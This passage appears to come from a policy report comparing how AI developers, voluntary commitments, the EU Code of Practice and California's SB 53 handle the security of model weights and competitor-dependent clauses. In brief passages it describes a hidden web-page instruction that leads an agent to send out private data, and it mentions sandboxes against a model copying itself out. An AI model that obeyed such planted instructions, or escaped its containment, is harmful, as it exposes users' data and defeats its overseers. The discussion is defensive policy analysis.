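| Amazon | Anyone without authorisation | Access only for approved groups of staff |
| Meta | "Hacking or exfiltration" by anyone | Access only for a core research team, or fewer people at critical risk |
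| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | Not named separately |

Microsoft's target is close to RAND's OC3. For models at critical risk, Microsoft promises its highest level of security but admits that the necessary methods need more work. xAI makes the boldest claim, which is that its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Such an attacker could be anyone from a lone hacker to one of the ten groups that Anthropic considers too capable for ASL-3 to stop.

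Microsoft names the attackers it aims to defend against, so readers can judge whether its measures fit them. Amazon describes its encryption and login controls in detail but doesn't say how strong an attacker they should withstand. Meta doesn't set such a target either. It promises protection at critical risk only as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost can limit how much protection it provides.

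Among developers with similarly capable models, OpenAI says the least about which outsiders might try to steal them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists encryption, approval by several people and restricted outbound traffic, but no class of outside attacker. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule for models at the Critical threshold, under which OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

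Astra was the first model to reach that threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and now considered the safeguards sufficient. It named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as routes to severe harm. It did not include theft of the weights, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it strengthened the protection and encryption of weights during Astra's development. Google expects states to want a model with these abilities, but OpenAI's September announcement leaves open whether Astra's weights could withstand a state's attempt to steal them.

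## What companies have jointly promised about security, and what the law now adds

Seven companies promised the US government, in identical words, to protect their model weights before any company had published a frontier safety policy. Companies have since repeated that promise to other governments and written policies to carry it out. The European Union and California now require parts of it by law.

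### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the third, companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for the weights of models they have not released. A company could satisfy the word "invest" by spending almost any amount, but the explanation under the heading is more specific. Each company agreed to:

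- treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property
- give access only to people whose jobs require it
- run a robust programme for detecting insider threats
- store and use the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

The list doesn't specify which attackers companies should defend against. It does set a standard for the insider programme, which has to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. That standard was demanding for Google, which had rebuilt its network after Operation Aurora. But a start-up that was careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still meet the commitment.

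The promise also applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models, so the promise, read literally, did not cover the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept the wording on weights but extended each company's promise to any model more powerful than its own current best. Without that change, a company well behind OpenAI could have trained several new models without having promised to protect them. Apple joined in July 2024.

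Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They turned the commitment on model weights into three yes-or-no questions about cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

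The companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17 per cent, the lowest score for any of the eight commitments. Eleven companies earned none. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, with two of a possible three points each.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because the companies had never agreed to publish their security practices, and some have good reason to keep them quiet. The researchers also credited only Anthropic with an insider-risk programme, although Google DeepMind had told the British government in 2023 that Google had a team for insider threats. The researchers may have required more than a mention, or they may have missed it. Even so, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders still could not tell whether most signatories had kept their promises.

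### The answers to the British government

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine subjects, including the security of model weights, and links to answers from the seven companies that had signed the first White House commitments.

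These answers describe what the companies do rather than promise anything, and they vary a great deal. OpenAI (2023) said that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft and that everyone else had to use the models through an API, which an outsider could in principle check. It also described penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, in which an outside firm checks whether a company's controls have worked as described over a period of months. Such an audit can expose carelessness, but the auditor does not simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

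Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* consists of three short paragraphs that refer readers to a blog post for details. Microsoft organised its answer around a general risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST. Because each company chose its own format and level of detail, readers could not compare the answers to see who protected weights best.

Google's answer contained an early version of what became a frontier safety policy. Google was considering sorting models into risk categories before training, with strict information security for the riskier ones. It thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need this.

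The British government did not require companies to adopt any of the practices it had collected. Its press release from the week before the summit, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI safety. Companies promised seven months later to follow best practices in this area.

### The Seoul commitments

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. They were the seven original White House signatories plus Cohere, IBM, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, xAI, the Chinese company Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

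The text mentions security twice. The signatories first affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", and the list of these repeats the White House heading on cybersecurity and insider threats. But it omits the explanation that made the heading useful, including the limits on staff access and the programme for detecting insiders. Later, the signatories promised to explain how they would keep risks within limits, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

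On security alone, Seoul therefore asked for less than the White House had. It asked for more in other respects, because each company also had to:

- set thresholds at which a risk from its models would become intolerable
- explain what it would do if a model reached one
- stop developing or deploying a model if it could not bring the risk below the threshold
- publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

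Each company still chooses its own thresholds, decides which controls count as robust, and judges whether it has met its own standard. A company that sets its thresholds high enough can go years without having to strengthen its security.

Publication is the easiest part to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing comparable.

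MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) are also among the companies that US agencies accused in September 2026 of distilling American models. The Seoul text doesn't cover this, since signatories promised to protect their own weights but made no promise about anyone else's models.

OpenAI repeated the White House phrase almost word for word in its answer to the British government. For the French summit, OpenAI (2025) again reported investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", this time calling the investments significant. Yet Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence that OpenAI had a programme for detecting insider threats. The company may well have had one, but outsiders could not confirm that from the repeated phrase.

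### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies have given the Frontier Model Forum part of the job of working out what such general promises mean in practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this nonprofit in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, which required signatories to create or join a body for sharing safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

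The Forum publishes technical reports and guidance on security. It also runs a private channel through which its six members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its director, Chris Meserole, described this work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. Meserole (2026) writes in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new capabilities of frontier AI do "not demand novel security practices". Many of the important controls are ones any well-defended company uses, such as layered defences, restricted access, penetration tests and constant monitoring.

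Developers' two main reasons for choosing a security measure are therefore less independent than they look. If Anthropic adopts a control because other Forum members use it, and they use it because Google and Microsoft learned its value from attacks on email, both reasons rest largely on the same experience. Agreement among six companies would be stronger evidence if each had tested the control on model weights.

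Meserole was more cautious about AI agents, and the Forum's advice is also more specific there. It divides an agent into four layers:

| Layer | What it is | How it can fail or be secured |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model | Fails in ways that are hard to predict |
| Harness | The software around the model that makes it work as an agent | Fails in ways that are hard to predict |
| Execution environment | The computer system in which the agent runs | Fixed rules can contain the damage |
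| Tools | Outside programs that the agent can use | Fixed rules can contain the damage |

Meserole conceded that traditional security never had to handle the failures of the first two layers, which fits poorly with the claim that nothing novel is needed. The testimony also gives a rule that an engineer could apply. An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, take in material from strangers and communicate with the outside world, because a web page with hidden instructions could then make it send the private data to an attacker. For riskier uses, a company can make sure that no single agent has all three abilities, although this makes the agent less useful.

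The Forum is limited as a source of standards because its members fund it and it does not inspect them. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that legal worries hold back some sharing. The six members had the six highest overall scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, but this doesn't show that membership improved anyone's practice, because they are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write policies.

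### What METR found in the published policies

METR's comparison of frontier safety policies identifies their common elements and quotes the companies' own words on each. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the December 2025 edition covers twelve. All twelve except the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company, include security for model weights.

METR's count of eleven companies out of twelve shows only that each of the eleven wrote something about security. Nvidia promises in one sentence to restrict the weights to essential staff and apply "rigorous security protocols", while Anthropic lists the attackers it considers, plans audits and requires independent testing. The count also leaves out signatories that never published a policy, and eleven is just over half of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul. METR says it is describing the policies, not judging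 them, and warns that it may have missed relevant passages.

The next table separates security measures from general language. It covers the security passages that METR quotes, and a company may use measures that it doesn't name in those passages.

| Measure | Companies that name it |
|---|---|
| Limits on who or what can reach the weights | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
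| Penetration tests or simulated attacks | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft |
| Encryption of the weights or other model data | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Physical limits on outgoing data | Microsoft, as a likely measure for critical-risk models |
| Protection against distillation | xAI |

Restricted access is the only measure in the table that most of the eleven policies name, and the one that the White House text spelled out most clearly in 2023. Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing data unusual and experimental. Microsoft now expects to need something similar, though only for models more dangerous than those it had at the time.

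Companies can use similar words to mean different things. Cohere lists many familiar controls, but METR notes that its policy focuses on risks to the businesses that use its products. Google and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, both draw on RAND's study in their policies. Google adopts RAND's levels as goals, whereas Magic promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states.

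G42's promises are the most strongly worded, but there is little evidence that its weights are harder to steal than other companies'. At the second of its four levels, G42 says it should be highly unlikely that any malicious organisation, even a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights. At the third, security should withstand concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets. The fourth repeats this promise but omits the algorithmic secrets, so as written it requires slightly less than the third. Anthropic has published far more about its controls, but its ASL-3 standard excluded states that specifically target the company.

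At least two of the policies have changed since METR compared them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Google revised its own in April. METR's quotations therefore show what these companies promised in late 2025.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but gives little detail about what this involves. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

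Under the Code's security section, signatories commit to protecting their models and the physical infrastructure behind them, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access or release stay "acceptable". Each signatory must first list the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The Code does not require every signatory to protect against foreign states, but a company whose model would plainly interest a state will find it hard to leave states off the list.

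On insiders, this goes further than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which since May 2025 has excluded employees who can request access to the weights.

The Code also lists measures, many of which resemble those that developers already describe:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- strong login checks and regular reviews of who has access
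- close inspection of any software that can read the weights
- background checks on people who could obtain access
- sandboxes that keep a model from copying itself out
- checks for tampering in the training data
- simulated attacks and, where needed, outside security reviews.

A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same purpose. The register is one of the most useful items on the list, because a company can't protect a copy it has forgotten about.

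Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They may use something less advanced only if it conclusively rules out the risk. The required standard rises as the field advances, so a control that was good enough in 2025 may not be enough in 2027.

The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. A thief would have little reason to steal such a model, and guarding it would do little for public safety. For other models, the commitment ends once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

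Unlike the White House and Seoul texts, the Code requires signatories to give an official body, the EU's AI Office, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Any public version may leave out details that would help an attacker. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

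### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

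SB 53's reference to modification goes beyond the White House wording because it covers an attacker who sabotages a model without taking it. The law requires a company to describe its own practices and makes that description binding, but it doesn't set a level of security, name particular attackers or list measures.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer writes that two people must approve every request for access to the weights, and another writes that it uses "appropriate access controls". If an engineer at each company reads the weights without asking anyone, the first developer has broken its framework and probably the law, while the second can argue that it has done neither, even though its security was no better.

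Some provisions of SB 53 make it harder for a developer to weaken or stop enforcing a security promise unnoticed. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids developers to punish certain employees, mainly those who work on serious safety risks, for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These protections could matter more for security than for most subjects, since an engineer may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has stopped enforcing a control.

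Some companies now keep the documents they write for regulators separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance document is the best place to start when looking for what a company must do by law. The voluntary policy may be more ambitious, but the company can usually change it more freely.

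SB 53 is weakest on reporting. A developer must tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for its own use, California might never hear of it. A company that has signed the EU Code would have to report the same theft to the AI Office within days.

### What is in force in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, the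 state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The Seoul commitments still stand, though no government can enforce them. It is less clear whether the White House commitments do. The companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count. A signatory could argue that SB 53 or the AI Act has replaced its promise to protect model weights. A critic could reply that California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their security, which is not the same as promising to restrict access and detect insider threats.

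Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to secure their weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes one that would go further than SB 53. Frontier developers would have to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly, and give a designated agency the details on request. They would also have a channel for reporting distillation attacks, which none of the joint promises of 2023 and 2024 mention.

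## How one company's security depends on what the others do

The joint promises and the new laws apply equally to every company they cover. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also written their own clauses under which their security can go up or down depending on how well competitors protect similar models.

To compare these clauses, let S be the security level a company applies to a model, R the level it recommends for a model with those abilities, and P the level a competitor, or peer, applies to a similar model. Each is a number on RAND's scale from 1 to 5. This is a simplification, because OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels and Anthropic uses them only in its recommendations to the industry.

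### Google's clause

Google considers a model's security acceptable if it reaches the recommended level. It also accepts a lower level that it judges adequate for other reasons. Its example of such a reason is that the protection matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with "similar capabilities or risk profiles". The condition is therefore:

S ≥ R, or S ≥ P

Google has to reach only the lower of R and its peers' security level, so its peers' level can reduce the requirement but never raise it above R. Google may also disregard both levels if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

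A separate passage lets Google lower R itself if a model can't do anything meaningfully different from publicly available models that have weaker security, because extra protection would then achieve little. Google calls the safety and security of frontier AI a global public good, and thinks its recommended levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

### OpenAI's clause

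OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a clause on marginal risk, which is the risk that one model adds, given the models that others have already made available. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and does not protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. OpenAI may then lower its requirements for that area of ability, but only if it:

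- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's framework normally requires its safeguards to meet a set standard. If OpenAI confirms that another developer's safeguards fall below that standard, it may let its own fall below it too, as long as they remain stronger than the other developer's. The framework elsewhere uses "safeguards" for both safety and security controls, so this clause probably covers the protection of weights.

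Suppose two companies both recommend level 4 security, but both are at level 2. Under Google's "at least as good" clause, each matches the other, so neither has to improve. Under OpenAI's "better" clause, neither could use the other as an excuse not to improve, because neither is more secure than the other.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause is stricter than that line suggests, because it sets four conditions. But the conditions are weak in that OpenAI decides whether it has met them and doesn't quantify a "meaningful" increase in risk.

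The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, although OpenAI still used it to classify Astra on 1 September. In the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, judged against OpenAI's own tiers. That passage makes no exception for cases where competitors have weaker safeguards.

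### Anthropic's two columns and three rules

Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans alongside its more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans whatever its competitors do, and an appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would make it do more.

| Rule | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Lead rule | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument, in line with its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if needed (S ≥ R) |
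| Matching rule | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Overall protection at least as good as theirs, with delays if needed (S ≥ P) |
| Catch-up rule | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to do as well, but not necessarily any delay |

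All three of Anthropic's rules raise security, whereas Google's and OpenAI's clauses can only lower it. But Anthropic starts from a lower level. Google and OpenAI start at the level they recommend, while Anthropic starts with what it is prepared to do alone, which for model weights is roughly its existing ASL-3 protection.

"Highly capable" here covers only models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The lead and matching rules therefore don't apply to a model that could replace world-leading weapons experts, even though Anthropic thinks such a model should probably have security close to SL4.

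The lead rule's requirement to delay also tends to lapse, because it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed a year to reach SL4, it could wait six months, until its competitors caught up, and then proceed without SL4.

Anthropic has extra duties when it relies on marginal risk. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must explain publicly:

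- how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it on their own. Google's clause does not require the company to announce that it has relied on a comparison with its peers.

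### A case with three competitors

Suppose a model warrants level 4 security, and three competitors protect equally capable models at levels 2, 3 and 3. All the models can automate AI research, so each of Anthropic's rules could apply. The first row of the table shows the lowest level that each company's clauses would allow in this case, and the other rows show the lowest level under different facts.

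| Competitors | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 2, 3 and 3, equal models | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | ASL-3, roughly level 3 |
| Levels 4, 4 and 4, equal models | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Levels 2, 4 and 4, equal models | 2 or 4 | 3 or 4 | ASL-3, plus an effort to adopt affordable measures from the companies at 4 |
| Levels 2, 3 and 3, much weaker models | 4 | 4 | 4, until the lead is gone |

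In the first row, Google's level depends on which competitor it chooses to match. Matching the weakest company would count as matching "other models", but a stricter reader could expect Google to match the other two. OpenAI needs stronger protection than the developer whose weak protection triggered the clause. If that is the company at level 2, OpenAI could drop to level 3. If it also needs stronger protection than the companies at level 3, it has to stay at level 4, assuming it can only move by whole levels. To drop at all, it would also have to show that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

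None of Anthropic's rules requires level 4 in the first row. The lead rule doesn't apply because the competitors have equal models, and the matching rule doesn't apply because they are not all well protected. The catch-up rule might help against employees who can request access to the weights, whom ASL-3 does not cover. If a competitor at level 3 had an affordable way to stop such employees, Anthropic would have to try to match it.

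The third row shows how much one careless company can loosen the requirements on the others. When all three competitors are at level 4, every company in the table must be at level 4 too. If one competitor drops to level 2 and the other two stay at level 4, Anthropic's matching rule no longer applies, OpenAI may be able to go down to level 3, and Google can argue for level 2.

### Which models are similar, and how anyone would know

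A model can equal another in biology and lag far behind it in hacking. OpenAI deals with this by adjusting its requirements only in the area where the competitor's model is dangerous. Google doesn't specify whether two models have to be similar overall or only in the ability that makes protection necessary. It also allows comparison with models that have similar "risk profiles", and two companies could easily disagree about which models those are.

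P is even harder to establish because companies keep most of their security secret. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of a set of security measures and found none at most of the companies they studied. A competitor's policy may require two people to approve access to the weights, but an outsider can't see whether the second person reads the requests.

The three companies handle this ignorance differently. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it can lower its protection, so if it knows nothing about its competitors, it stays at R. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before its rules require more, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. If it knows nothing, it stays with its own plan. Google sets no standard of proof. Because companies usually lack this information, OpenAI's approach is the safest of the three for the public.

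### The argument for acting together

Google and Anthropic both think that one company's security achieves much less if the others don't improve theirs. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The first has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, and the second has a 60 per cent chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is one minus the chance that neither happens:

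1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64

The table shows what happens to this 64 per cent when the companies change their security.

| First company's chance of theft | Second company's chance of theft | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 64% |
| 1% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% |

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the chance of theft in a given year is 10 per cent at the first and 60 per cent at the second. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen that year is 64 per cent. If the first company works very hard and cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, that combined chance falls by less than 4 points, because a thief can still get an equal model from the second company. If the second company instead becomes as careful as the first was, the combined chance falls by 45 points.

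A company should be willing to spend less on security if someone is likely to steal an equally capable model from another company anyway. In an earlier example, cutting the chance of a $10 billion harm from 5 to 2 per cent was worth $300 million. If there is a 60 per cent chance of such a theft elsewhere, the same improvement helps only in the other 40 per cent of cases, so it is worth $120 million.

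The problem can arise even if no company is especially careless. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 67 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls only to 60 per cent, so each company can say that its own effort would make little difference. If all five make the same cut, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

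These figures are invented, but they support Google's claim that its recommendations do far more good if the whole field follows them. They also support common rules, because an agreement or a law can raise security at all five companies at once. They give much less support to a company that wants to lower its own security, because in the example with two companies, the chance of at least one theft rises from 64 to 84 per cent if the first becomes as careless as the second.

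### When one company's security still matters

The calculation assumes that the two models are equally capable. If the first company's model is much better, a thief who steals the second company's model gets something less dangerous, and the first company's improvement from 10 to 1 per cent has its full effect. A leading developer therefore can't justify weak security by pointing to companies behind it. Anthropic's lead rule reflects this, and so does Google's clause if "similar" is read strictly, because no other company has a model similar to a clear leader's.

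It also assumes that a second theft does no further harm. That would be true if the first thief published the weights, but a state is more likely to keep them secret. A criminal gang that then stole the other company's model could sell it to people the state would never have supplied. If every theft did the same harm, the useful measure would be the average number of thefts a year. The first company's improvement cuts that from 0.7 to 0.61, which is the full 9 points again.

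Thefts at different companies would not be independent. A hacker who fails at a well-protected company may turn to a weaker one. If the first company's improvement raised the second's chance of theft from 60 to 63 per cent, the total risk would hardly change. Companies may also depend on the same software or suppliers, so one flaw could expose them all.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of one company's example. If the first company cut its chance to 1 per cent and the second responded by cutting its own to 10 per cent, the total would be 11 per cent. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies later introduced biological-weapons filters like its own. But under a clause like Google's, a company that weakens its security also lowers the standard that its competitors have to match.

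### Published weights

The argument is strongest when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Nobody then needs to steal one, so the second company's 60 per cent becomes 100 per cent. The first company's security still protects its business, but it makes no difference to whether dangerous people can get such a model.

If a fourth company in the earlier case published the weights of an equally capable model, that model's level of protection would be zero, and Google could argue that almost any level matches it. OpenAI would have to stay above zero and show that it was not adding meaningfully to the risk. Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections, because it plans to maintain them whatever others do, but its matching rule would be unlikely to apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is presumably impossible for an open-weight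 model to meet even the first of Anthropic's industry recommendations on weapons.

However, the published model has to be equal in the ability that matters. Its developer may have removed dangerous biology from the training data, which could make the model much less useful for making a weapon even if it does as well on general tests. And if open models take eight months to catch up with a frontier model, good security gives governments and other defenders those eight months to prepare.

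This argument does not fully support Google's passage on lowering R. The passage refers to "publicly available models" with weaker security, which could include a model that people use through an app while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Even if such a model is poorly guarded, its weights may not have been stolen. In the example with two companies, the second company has a 40 per cent chance each year of avoiding theft, and in those years the first company's security determines whether a thief gets the model.

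### The dispute over Anthropic's change

The opening summary of Anthropic's 2025 policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This suggested that Anthropic would stop if it could not protect a model well enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it no longer makes that promise.

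Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the capability thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but found it hard to persuade others on such evidence. Second, the US government had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the stronger protections alone.

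The third reason bears most directly on weights, but Anthropic's evidence for it is weak. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help. But the level it now leaves to the industry is roughly SL4, and a company that cannot stop a state's top-priority operation may still be able to stop a routine one. Anthropic could have argued that SL4 was too expensive for one company to adopt alone, but that is a different claim and would need figures.

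Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stopped to improve its protection while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The theft calculation neither supports nor refutes this. The argument depends on whether the company that stays in the race is more careful than the one that would replace it, and every developer has an interest in believing that it is the more careful one.

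In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) write that they first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but came to view it more positively. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Under the original policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote to the second version, Anthropic broadened this exception, saying it might also lower its protections if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, it promised to press the US government for regulation.

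On this reading, Anthropic's commitments were always conditional, and the new policy changed their starting point. The old policy started with strong protection that Anthropic could lower if others were careless. The new one starts with weaker protection that Anthropic will raise if others are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the stronger protection stays in place only under the old policy.

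Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could honor its promise and stop, at the risk of falling behind. It could leave the promise in place and use the footnote to go ahead, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise the company won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to stop.

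Anthropic still has a reason to play down marginal risk, because it can justify going ahead by arguing that this risk is small. But it now has to make that argument in public and get its board and trustees to approve it, which should make a weak argument harder to hide. Anthropic also has less reason than before to avoid admitting that a model has reached a threshold. Under the old policy, that admission could trigger very costly measures.

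Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also worry that Anthropic sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, a promise that would not depend on its competitors.

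Mowshowitz is much more critical. In his view, the old levels were useful to outsiders because Anthropic had to either do what it had promised, even if that later proved expensive, or admit that it had not. Now it has to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself. He also fears that Anthropic will no longer preserve its ability to stop, or even seriously consider stopping.

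He also notices that the three rules don't cover a strong competitor with worse safety measures when Anthropic has no clear lead, which he considers the most likely situation. For example, Anthropic has no obligation to reach level 4 when its competitors are at levels 2, 3 and 3. He assumes that in practice Anthropic would go ahead as long as it considered itself sufficiently safer than the competitor.

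Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's policy no longer sets a level of security against targeted state attacks that a model must have before release, whatever competitors do. But he goes too far when he writes that nothing stands between a finished model and its release, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant decisions to deploy a model. An officer who thinks a model needs SL4 can try to hold it back, but can't point to a rule that requires SL4.

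Anthropic hopes to keep up the pressure with a published roadmap of safety goals, and has promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. According to Mowshowitz, the first roadmap aimed for a broad improvement in security by 1 July 2027, while Anthropic thought automated AI research could arrive as early as the start of that year. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but a model capable of automating AI research could still arrive before the security improvement was complete.

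The critics' strongest prediction, that Anthropic would not even consider slowing down, now looks too pessimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. But voluntary steps don't answer the critics' main complaint, that Anthropic had stopped binding itself in advance, because the company can later drop any step that its policy doesn't require.

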